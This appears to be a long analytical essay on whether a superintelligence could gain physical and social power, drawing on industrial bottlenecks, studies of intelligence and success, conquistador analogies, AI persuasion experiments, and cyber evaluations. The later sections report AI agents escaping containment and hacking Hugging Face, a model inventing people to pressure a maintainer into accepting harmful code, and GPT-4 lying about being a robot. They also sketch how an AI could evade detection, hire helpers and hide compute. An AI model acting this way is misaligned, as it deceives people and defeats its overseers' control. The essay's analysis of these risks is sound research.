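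In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill claim that the case for runaway growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to agree is that doubling the number of factories can roughly double the output of robots without any new ideas, whereas doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the number of discoveries. For the same reason, the first doubling depends more on equipment than on intelligence. If the estimate is about right, the physical work of building a new industrial base would take a superintelligence years, which is longer than the days in the mail-order scenario but less than a century.

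### Faster coding, slower releases

Software is a good place to look for weak links because programmers have AI tools and leave detailed records of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

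Developers who used every type of AI tool, including agents that work on their own, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before. They saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and released 1.3 times as many finished versions of software. The gain shrank at each stage because people still had to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two had equal weight and human effort stayed the same, unlimited output from one stage would raise the output of the next by only 26 percent.

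The researchers also counted new apps in four online stores. The number rose in most of the stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

The estimate applies to tools that did nothing at the release stage, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI did that work too. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a gain of a given size helps more the closer it comes to the finished product, because fewer human stages remain to reduce its effect. A superintelligence that could test, review and release software by itself would avoid most of those stages, though it would still need people to use the result. The study also followed developers for only about 30 weeks, and large projects may take longer than that to release anything. It covered only public projects and measured quality only indirectly.

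### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies have an especially strong reason to remove the slow steps in their own work, since a better AI can help build the next one. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its products and systems, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company suspects is also too high.

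The gains are largest where a computer can check the result. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025 Anthropic's best model made the program about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 a newer model made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest a better next step. Another model rated the best system's suggestion above the human choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked only wrong turns, the human choices were easier to beat than usual.

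These figures measure coding and experiments, not progress in AI itself. Anthropic measures that progress by the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. In its examples, a model from March 2024 could do four-minute tasks, one from a year later managed about an hour and a half, and one from a year after that managed twelve hours. The length grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second, although Claude wrote far more of the code in the second. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and progress might have been slower without the extra help. But these examples don't show that an eightfold increase in code made progress anything like eight times faster.

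Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any more researchers or computers. They start with the efficiency of algorithms, meaning how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Progress accelerates by itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

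Here *a* is the percentage change in research speed that comes directly from making algorithms 1 percent more efficient. It is negative if each discovery makes the next one harder. The same gain raises the AI's ability by *c* percent, and each 1 percent rise in ability speeds up research by *b* percent. If *a* is −1, for instance, *b* × *c* has to be more than 2 for an explosion to occur. Good's argument that better machines must lead to an explosion leaves this condition out.

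Bottlenecks can make *b* shrink as AI improves. AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model. Progress can also come in spurts. Suppose the total computation required is the sum of two parts and AI can reduce only one of them. Once that part is close to zero, the other part determines the total, as in Amdahl's law. The 52-fold gain in Anthropic's test may partly be such a spurt, since speedups to a fixed program are easy to check and eventually reach a limit.

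To apply the condition, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They calculate that for acceleration to last, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that since coding agents arrived, each point has made it about 9 percent more productive. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive, rather than the required 4 times or so. But the estimate has been rising. In *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), an informal note for METR, which tests AI systems, two of the co-authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

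The 9 percent estimate is for systems that still need people to choose problems and judge results. A superintelligence by definition would not need them, so that bottleneck would disappear, but the need for experiments would remain. Even if AI research accelerated, other work might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which help the rest of the economy, and note that the narrow ones could advance quickly without the broad ones. A machine could become very good at improving itself and still know too little about batteries or farming to change either much.

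### Chips and power

Even a mind made of software needs machines to run on. Anthropic lists chip production and the expansion of the electricity grid among the things that could stall AI. Cunningham and colleagues add that better algorithms have so far depended on growth in computing, which shortages of power or capital might slow. Shortages of chips and power equipment have already appeared. In late 2025 data centres were buying so many memory chips that prices rose sharply, and the manufacturer Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers. Companies that wanted large gas turbines to power new data centres faced waits of several years. A new chip factory also takes years to build and equip, so manufacturers can't quickly make many more chips when prices rise.

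These shortages show that factories can fail to keep up with money and demand even when everyone knows what to build. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which could also get more out of existing chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that better methods reduced the computation needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. If a superintelligence found another improvement of that size, it could probably train a better successor on the hardware it already had. A lack of chips therefore limits thinking less strictly than a lack of steel limits bridge building, though more efficient thinking wouldn't produce the missing steel.

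### Permission and adoption

A superintelligence could sometimes shorten the wait for permission. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically asked to join the grid about five years earlier. Engineers spent part of that time calculating how each plant would affect the network, which a superintelligence could do almost at once. Most of the rest went on negotiating, getting permits and building.

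People can sometimes avoid the wait. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed about 100,000 AI chips in an old factory in Memphis in 122 days, partly by running gas turbines on-site instead of waiting for enough power from the grid. Local campaigners objected that the turbines polluted the air and that the company should have got permits first. A superintelligence could look for similar shortcuts everywhere, but many would draw objections from people with the power to block them.

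Adoption can be slow even when nobody objects. American factories began to use electric motors in the 1880s, but in 1900 motors still supplied less than 5 percent of their machines' power. Many owners replaced one big steam engine with one big motor and gained little. The large gains came mostly in the 1920s, after owners had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged their factories around the flow of work. A superintelligence could have explained this to owners in 1885, and some would have rebuilt at once. Others would have needed a good reason to scrap buildings and steam engines that had decades of use left.

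## Intelligence, authority and resources among people

Owning a factory in 1885 gave a person the authority to decide whether to install electric motors there, even without understanding them. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Patel (2026) argues that most power works this way. He starts with a conversation in which he defined intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, by success in achieving one's goals. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, closely followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that, by the same definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

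If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are clearly not the most intelligent. Patel writes that "the physicists are not running the world", and he suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of intelligence than with height. He thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get a great many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the legitimacy of the American government, which gives him authority.

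Gaining or losing authority can change a person's power enormously while their intelligence stays the same. For example, an outgoing American president loses command of the armed forces at noon on 20 January without becoming any less intelligent. But this doesn't show how people get authority in the first place, and intelligence might help a great deal with that.

Patel also thinks intelligence benefits groups more than individuals. Richard Trevithick, who built one of the first high-pressure steam engines, died poor. Britain had many people like him, and their inventions helped it win an empire. A superintelligence's inventions might likewise mainly add to the power of whoever owned it.

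Patel therefore expects fully automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than a single AI to outthink the rest of the world. This plausibly explains where a machine would get its resources, because a firm that makes better or cheaper products can earn them without tricking or fighting anyone. Even if such a firm produced a billion dollars' worth of goods in its first year and doubled its output every year, it would need about 16 years to reach half of today's world output. For at least part of that time it would depend on customers, suppliers and courts, and its shareholders could replace its managers. Patel accepts that a digital mind could seek power and have all of Trump's skills and drives, but he says that training AI to be good at tasks like coding doesn't select strongly for those traits.

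### How clever successful people are

Patel gives no data, but psychologists and economists have studied how intelligence relates to success for a century. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) reprints a 2007 analysis in which the sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined results for 65 samples from Western countries, mostly the United States. Researchers had tested the intelligence of the people in each sample and recorded their education, occupation or income at least three years later. The first three rows of the table come from the best of these studies, which tested people before they were 19, on average, and followed up after they had turned 29. The last two rows come from other researchers' analyses that Strenze collected.

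| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Share of the differences between people it accounts for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level of education | 0.56 | 31% |
| Status of occupation | 0.45 | 20% |
| Income | 0.23 | 5% |
| Becoming the leader of a group | 0.25 | 6% |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 0.5% |

Someone who scores higher than 84 percent of people on an intelligence test will therefore, on average, be near the 71st percentile for education but only near the 59th for income. Parents' income predicts a person's income about as well as intelligence does. The figure for negotiation is the most relevant to power over other people, but it comes from only five studies with 862 participants.

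These correlations make Patel's observation about presidents and physicists less informative than it seems. Suppose that power and intelligence both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8, far higher than any in the table. In a population of a million, about fifty people would typically be more intelligent than the most powerful person. With a correlation of 0.45, about 15,000 would be. So even if intelligence were the most important cause of power, we should expect the most powerful people to be less intelligent than many others. One of Patel's readers makes a similar point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

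Sweden and Finland have unusually good data on people near the top because both countries required nearly all young men to take an intelligence test for military service. The men took it at about 18 or soon after, before they had careers, and researchers can compare their scores with official records of what they did later.

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men. Men with higher wages scored clearly higher on cognitive tests. But above about €60,000 a year the average score stopped rising, at one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than about 84 percent of men. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) adds that differences in prestige among doctors, judges, professors and members of parliament were unrelated to their scores.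 The researchers suspect that luck and family background decide who gets the very highest wages, but their data show only that test scores don't decide it.

However, the plateau may not exist elsewhere. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) found that among more than 300,000 Finnish men aged 35 to 45, average ability scores rose fastest near the top of the earnings distribution. Men in the top 1 percent of earners were at the 80th percentile for ability on average, compared with the 68th for men at about the 90th percentile of earnings. Terviö could not explain the difference between the two countries. He counted business income as well as wages, which may matter, and he calls his draft very preliminary.

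Chief executives have power over people as well as money. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2017) covers 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company was in the top 17 percent for intelligence, and fewer than one in five heads of large companies were in the top 5 percent. The best predictor of becoming a chief executive was what the researchers call non-cognitive ability, meaning traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Army psychologists had judged these traits in an interview. Intelligence was the second-best predictor and height the third, so Patel's guess about height is wrong for this group.

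On the three traits combined, the median head of a large company was in the top 5 percent. But for every such executive, more than a hundred other Swedish managers had a better combination of traits and never ran a large company in those years. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary for heading a large company but not sufficient. Some of those managers may not have wanted the job. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the cleverest people would find that the pay doesn't make up for the pressure and uncertainty.

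The results for politicians are similar. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used records of everyone who ran for a Swedish municipal council or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010, more than 200,000 people. Male mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the army's intelligence test, and male members of parliament 0.84, which is higher than about 80 percent of men. Family background explains only a small part of the difference, because elected politicians also scored well above their own brothers.

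Doctors had the highest scores of the professions compared, followed by academics in economics and politics, who were ahead of mayors and most chief executives. But the academics had some of the lowest scores for leadership. Mayors in Sweden are more influential than ordinary members of parliament, but slightly less intelligent on average. So Patel is right that the cleverest people are not the most powerful. But in all these studies the typical person near the top was cleverer than about four out of five others, which would be very unlikely if intelligence made no difference.

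### Clever individuals and clever nations

For his claim about groups, Patel relies on the economist Garett Jones (not the Jones who studies weak links). In *Hive Mind*, Jones argues that people with higher test scores tend to be more patient and more cooperative, so a country with many such people benefits in ways that no single person's wage would show. Patient people save more, for example, and their savings pay for machines that raise everybody's output. Overcoming Bias's review of the book, also titled *Hive Mind*, quotes Jones's early estimate that IQ matters about six times more for nations than for individuals. Roughly, one extra IQ point goes with 1 percent higher wages for a person but 6 percent higher output per worker for a country.

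The economist Kling suggests in *Great Minds and Hive Minds* that the strong correlation among nations may be a statistical artifact, because averaging removes noise. Suppose IQ and income have a correlation of 0.23 among 1,000 people who don't influence each other. If we sort them by IQ into ten groups of 100 and compare the groups' averages, the correlation rises to about 0.9, because individual luck mostly cancels out within each group.

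Averaging raises the correlation without changing how much income goes with each IQ point, apart from a modest correction for test errors. It can't turn 1 percent into 6 percent, so Jones's estimate needs another explanation. One is that he has cause and effect partly reversed. Average scores in many countries rose by several points per decade during the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), far too fast for genetic change. Better schooling and nutrition are likely reasons, and richer countries can afford more of both. Bayesian Investor's *Hive Mind* (2016) treats this as a serious possibility but argues that the evidence for Jones is stronger in some places. Hong Kong and Taiwan already had high scores in the 1960s, before they became rich, while Saudi Arabia became rich through oil and has lower scores.

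These are only a few countries, and they differ in many other ways, such as trade policy and government. The scores are also unreliable. Many comparisons use a collection by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who estimated some countries' missing scores from those of their neighbours and based others on small or unrepresentative samples. Critics have objected most strongly to their figures for Africa. Slate Star Codex, another blog, calls the book's hypothesis intriguing but says Jones asks too few follow-up questions.

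Groups can do things that individuals can't. No single person could make a computer chip from raw materials, whatever their IQ, but companies do it by combining the knowledge of many thousands of people. We can't tell from national IQ scores how much of a group's power comes from the intelligence of its members and how much from its size, laws and history.

### Why superhuman minds might be different

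All of these studies compare people with other people, and human intelligence covers a narrow range. As with the clever volunteers in the forecasting tournament, this makes any effect of intelligence look smaller than it is. If a unit of intelligence adds *b* to a person's success, the correlation between the two is

*r* = *bs*/√(*b*²*s*² + *n*²),

where *s* is how widely intelligence varies in the population and *n* is how much everything else varies. For income, *r* is 0.23, so we can set *s* = 1, *b* = 0.23 and *n* = 0.97. If intelligence varied ten times as widely and each unit still added the same amount, the correlation would be 0.92. Intelligence would then explain most of the differences in income, although its effect per unit would be no greater than before.

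This calculation assumes that the effect continues at the same rate outside the range anyone has measured, which is what people disagree about. The Swedish plateau is weak evidence against that assumption, and the Finnish data are weak evidence for it. IQ scores can't resolve the disagreement, because they are rankings converted into numbers. A score of 160 means that someone does better than all but about one person in 30,000, so a score for a machine that does better than everyone would have no clear meaning.

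The human correlations also have mixed causes. Strenze describes three explanations for why intelligence predicts success: intelligent people may solve more of life's problems, they may come from homes that help with both tests and careers, or schools and employers may choose people with high scores. He finds support for the first two. Intelligence still predicts success after researchers control for parents' education, occupation and income, and most measures of family background still predict success after they control for intelligence. Researchers have hardly studied the third explanation.

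Although a machine has no parents to pay for its education, something like the third explanation may apply to it, because companies already choose AI models partly by their test scores and then give them access to real work. A machine's other traits could also differ from ours. Adams and colleagues found that temperament matters more than intelligence for becoming a chief executive. People can't do much to change their temperament, but developers can train an AI to be calm, persistent or agreeable. Unlike the cleverest managers in Sweden, an AI also need not find a chief executive's job too stressful.

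The biggest difference between people and AI may be that people can't copy themselves. A brilliant engineer who wants a thousand equally brilliant colleagues has to find them, pay them and persuade them to agree. One of Patel's readers replies that a single AI is a collective, because it can run many copies that share what they know. If Garett Jones is right that ability helps most in groups, the weak correlation for individuals is the wrong guide to AI, whose copies would be more like a nation than a person. A reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that human groups have to combine one member's understanding of physics with another's understanding of people, while a machine might have both.

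For the reasons given in these replies, a machine could have the abilities of a large organization without recruiting anyone. But those abilities wouldn't give it authority, which depends on other people's willingness to obey. A foreign company with a million excellent employees can't command the local police. It has to stay within the law, win the support of people who have authority, or have enough resources of its own not to need their support.

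### Playing without a queen

A new superintelligence would probably begin with far fewer resources than the people around it, so it matters how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. Chess allows a clean measurement of this because one player can start with fewer pieces. A queen is usually counted as nine points, a rook as five, a knight or bishop as three, and a pawn as one, so each side normally begins with 39 points. Starting without a knight removes 8 percent of a player's points, and starting without a queen removes 23 percent.

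In 2016 the chess program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him small advantages such as an extra pawn. It won 2½–1½. In 2020 it played six games without one of its knights against David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster, and lost 5–1. Komodo was far stronger than any human on equal terms, but that wasn't enough to make up for the missing knight.

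More recent programs have done better. The developers of Leela Chess Zero trained special versions of it to start with a piece missing. Without a knight, it has beaten grandmasters in games lasting a few minutes. Without its queen, it beats many good amateurs, though a grandmaster with enough time to think should still win. Most chess programs choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply perfectly, which is little use when perfect replies would win anyway. The special versions look for complicated positions in which a person is likely to make mistakes.

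The program therefore wins because its opponents make mistakes, and its chances depend on how many they make. An extra queen helps a grandmaster much more than a beginner, who may soon lose it. Similarly, a government that knew how to use its advantages would be much harder to defeat than one that didn't, even if their armies and budgets were equal.

Chess is an imperfect guide to conflicts outside it, and Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, have misled people because their designers made them reward strategic reasoning. Some differences favour a real superintelligence, which, unlike a chess program, could acquire more resources, recruit people from the other side and act without waiting its turn. Other differences favour people. The rules of chess never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can play millions of practice games against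 itself. A machine trying to take power would have no exact copy of society to practise on, and its opponents could call in help or switch it off.

### The Spanish conquests

History offers examples but no fixed rules. In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo criticizes a simple model of military takeover in which a force needs more power than all its opponents combined before it can win. He points to the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century, in which very small forces took over large areas within a few years.

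Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor Moctezuma prisoner. The Aztecs drove him out the next year and killed hundreds of his men, but he returned with a much larger army and captured the city in 1521. In Peru in 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa, although an Inca army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 as part of a Portuguese plan to control Indian Ocean trade.

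One objection is that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan before the final siege and killed many of its defenders, including Moctezuma's successor. The Inca empire had just been through a civil war, which began after the previous ruler died, probably in an epidemic. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo predicted that disease in Peru would turn out to matter mainly because it reduced the number of troops and started that war. But disease can't explain Afonso's victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same illnesses as Europeans for centuries.

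Local allies are a more serious objection. About 98 percent of Cortés's army were local people, many of them from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. A large coalition of the Aztecs' enemies defeated the empire with Spanish help, so it is misleading to say that 500 Spaniards did. This makes the example less impressive as a feat of arms but perhaps more relevant to AI, because a machine that could recruit one side in an existing conflict would need few soldiers of its own. But the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight, and Cortés could not have created decades of hostility by being clever.

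Kokotajlo also chose cases in which the smaller side won. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with horses, steel weapons and about 300 men, only four of whom reached Mexico. Counting such failures would give a better idea of the odds, though even a small chance of success would matter if many machines could try. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spanish accounts presented the conquest as a just war and made the local people seem childlike, so they may also exaggerate how easily the Aztecs were fooled.

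The conquests are also weak evidence about intelligence, because the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas but had better equipment. Kokotajlo guessed that steel armour had mattered most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, but gave that exact order only a 20 percent chance of being right. The Spaniards also knew things their opponents didn't. Pizarro knew how Cortés had captured Moctezuma, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of Mexico. A superintelligence might gain comparable advantages, but it would first have to build the technology and obtain the information.

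Cortés and Pizarro soon lost control of the lands they had conquered. From thousands of miles away, the king of Spain removed Cortés as governor within about five years of the fall of Tenochtitlan, and later sent a viceroy to rule. Rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541. Both men had won through boldness and skill, but their soldiers and settlers still accepted the king's authority. Their success had also depended on interpreters. At first Cortés needed two to talk to the Aztecs, one who translated his Spanish into Maya and a woman named Malintzin who translated the Maya into Nahuatl.

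## Acting through persuasion and computer networks

A superintelligence without a body or any new technology would have to act through people or computers. It could talk to millions of people at once in their own languages and send commands to any machine whose software it could reach. Nobody can test these abilities in a superintelligence, but researchers have measured how well current AI systems persuade people and break into computers. In 2026, some of those systems broke into real companies without permission.

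### How well AI persuades people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table gives the average change in opinion relative to that group.

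| Persuaders | Number of people | Change in opinion (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching tool, which let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, narrowed the gap with the AI but didn't close it. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

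Most of this advantage seems to have come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 at the slower pace. Persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

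The experiments therefore don't show that the AI understood its listeners better than the debaters did. They also suggest that reading speed would limit even a smarter persuader. At a typical 240 words a minute, six replies of 294 words take about seven minutes to read, which is already half of the conversation. A superintelligence might choose its words much better, but it couldn't say much more in the same time.

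In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by 21.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, people who had talked to the AI about the charity were no more generous with a new £1 bonus.

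Two large experiments of 2025 fit this pattern. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, some of the same researchers tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. About two-fifths of the effect remained when they surveyed some participants again a month later. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for candidates before real elections. A chat moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points. The effect was smaller in the United States presumably because Americans had already heard more about their candidates.

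### Acting against one's own interest

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They thought human persuaders were already nearly as good as possible. They also dismissed tests in which people donated a small bonus to charity, because people often donate without any pressure.

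People risk nothing by changing a rating, and the donors risked a pound at most, so the new results don't refute the prediction as worded. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, goes too far if it counts the prediction as already falsified. But the results weaken the reason for the prediction. If world champions can be this far from the best possible performance at changing opinions, it is less likely that anyone is close to the best possible performance at changing behaviour.

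Another experiment came closer to testing the prediction. People earned money for correct quiz answers while either a paid human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them, sometimes towards wrong answers. The AI steered them more successfully, which cost some of them money. Like most fraud victims, they didn't know they were acting against their own interest.

Fraud also shows that human-level persuasion can be powerful. Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, much of it to people who simply lied to them. An AI no more convincing than a human swindler could hold millions of conversations at once, far more than any person can.

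### From a changed mind to obedience

Some plans need only one person's help. In the mail-order nanotechnology scenario, somebody has to receive the vials and mix the contents. If one person in a thousand would agree to this, a machine that asked ten thousand people would almost certainly find a helper. But if one person in a hundred would call the police, the machine would have only about one chance in eleven of finding a helper before the first report. It could improve these odds by choosing whom to ask, or by presenting the job as ordinary paid work.

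Other plans need people to keep obeying for years. During that time, someone working for a machine talks to friends, reads the news and sees what the work leads to. Rivals can use persuasive AI too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain a change of opinion or increase it. Even if they did, agreeing with a speaker is different from taking orders, and most people who take orders do so because of a salary, a law or an institution they trust. If human behaviour is partly chaotic, a machine would also have to stay in contact with its followers, because it could not predict their reactions far ahead.

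The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to its *Incident Report*, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, in July 2026, it tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the volunteer in charge to accept it, but the volunteer refused.

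This differed from the experiments in almost every important way. The volunteer could take time, examine the code and refuse without losing anything. One refusal isn't evidence that everybody would refuse, and the institute thought several of the attempts had nearly succeeded.

### Breaking into test networks

The AI Security Institute also builds simulated company networks to test how far AI models can get into them. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one in which taking over the whole network requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, the institute reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed a simulation of the computers that run industrial equipment in 3 of 10. These networks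 were small and had no defenders, and the models started with access to them.

The institute then spent five months building a network called Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no deliberate way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, typically in about 15 hours and for $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. A moderate gain in ability may therefore have raised the success rate from zero to 100%. Results can jump like this when a task has a definite end point and partial progress doesn't count.

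Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limitations. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization or escape the notice of a good security team. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling".

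### Breaking into real ones

The largest real attack began inside OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The test involved roughly 700 agents, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI meant most of them to work separately and without internet access. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving each other messages in May, and one reached the internet on 26 May. In July they searched for answers to the test at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Within about three days they were running programs on dozens of its servers and had obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

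That day, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. It later locked away the model that had done most of the damage. Hugging Face had already found the intruders "largely with AI of our own" (quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*). Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that they no longer worked.

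These events are good evidence that AI can quickly turn reasoning into effects when the equipment is already in place. The agents used existing computers and got further in three days than most human intruders would. The attack is weak evidence of control, because the agents kept their access only while nobody was resisting. Breaking into Hugging Face also didn't improve their scores, because most of them already had the correct answers and mistakenly believed that the scoring required something more.

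The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes a more alarming view, saying in Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* that OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computers. He is right that the company did not control them for a while. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, so the agents had weeks they would not have had at a more attentive company. But people can lose control of a system without the AI gaining it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes an Anthropic model that accidentally cut off the computer it was trying to enter, which made its task impossible.

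Staying in a network is harder than entering it, because an intruder has to avoid detection every day. If defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing the intruder each day, it has about a 6 percent chance of lasting the 54 days between 26 May and 19 July, and practically no chance of lasting a year. If the daily chance is 0.5 percent, it has a 16 percent chance of lasting a year. A superintelligence might hide well enough to keep the daily chance far lower, and could copy itself elsewhere before anyone found it. But it would give defenders more to notice as it did more with its access.

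### From a computer to the physical world

An intruder in a computer network can cause immediate physical effects if the computers run physical equipment. In December 2015, human hackers remotely cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. The hackers had enough access to cause a blackout but not enough to make it last. Using the grid for a project of their own would have been much harder, because building something takes far more control than doing damage.

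A machine would need money before it could build anything. Stealing it is difficult even with access to a bank. In 2016 hackers ordered transfers of almost a billion dollars from the account of Bangladesh's central bank, but got away with only $81 million because other banks stopped or reversed most of the payments. A capable machine could sell plenty of useful work, which would be safer than stealing. But it would still need an account in the name of a person or company, and a court could freeze that account.

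An AI with money could hire people without having to win them over. In 2023 testers had GPT-4 ask a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out computer programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers helped with parts of this, but the exchange shows how little persuasion a small paid job requires. Hired workers could also rent a workshop, order equipment and assemble it from instructions. A large factory would be harder to hide, since it needs suppliers, permits and a grid connection, and many people would see at least part of the operation.

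The machine would also have to keep paying for its computers. Electricity for a data centre that uses 100 megawatts continuously would cost about $53 million a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the machine ran on stolen computing time, someone else would be billed. Smaller or more efficient versions would be cheaper to run and easier to hide, though perhaps less capable.

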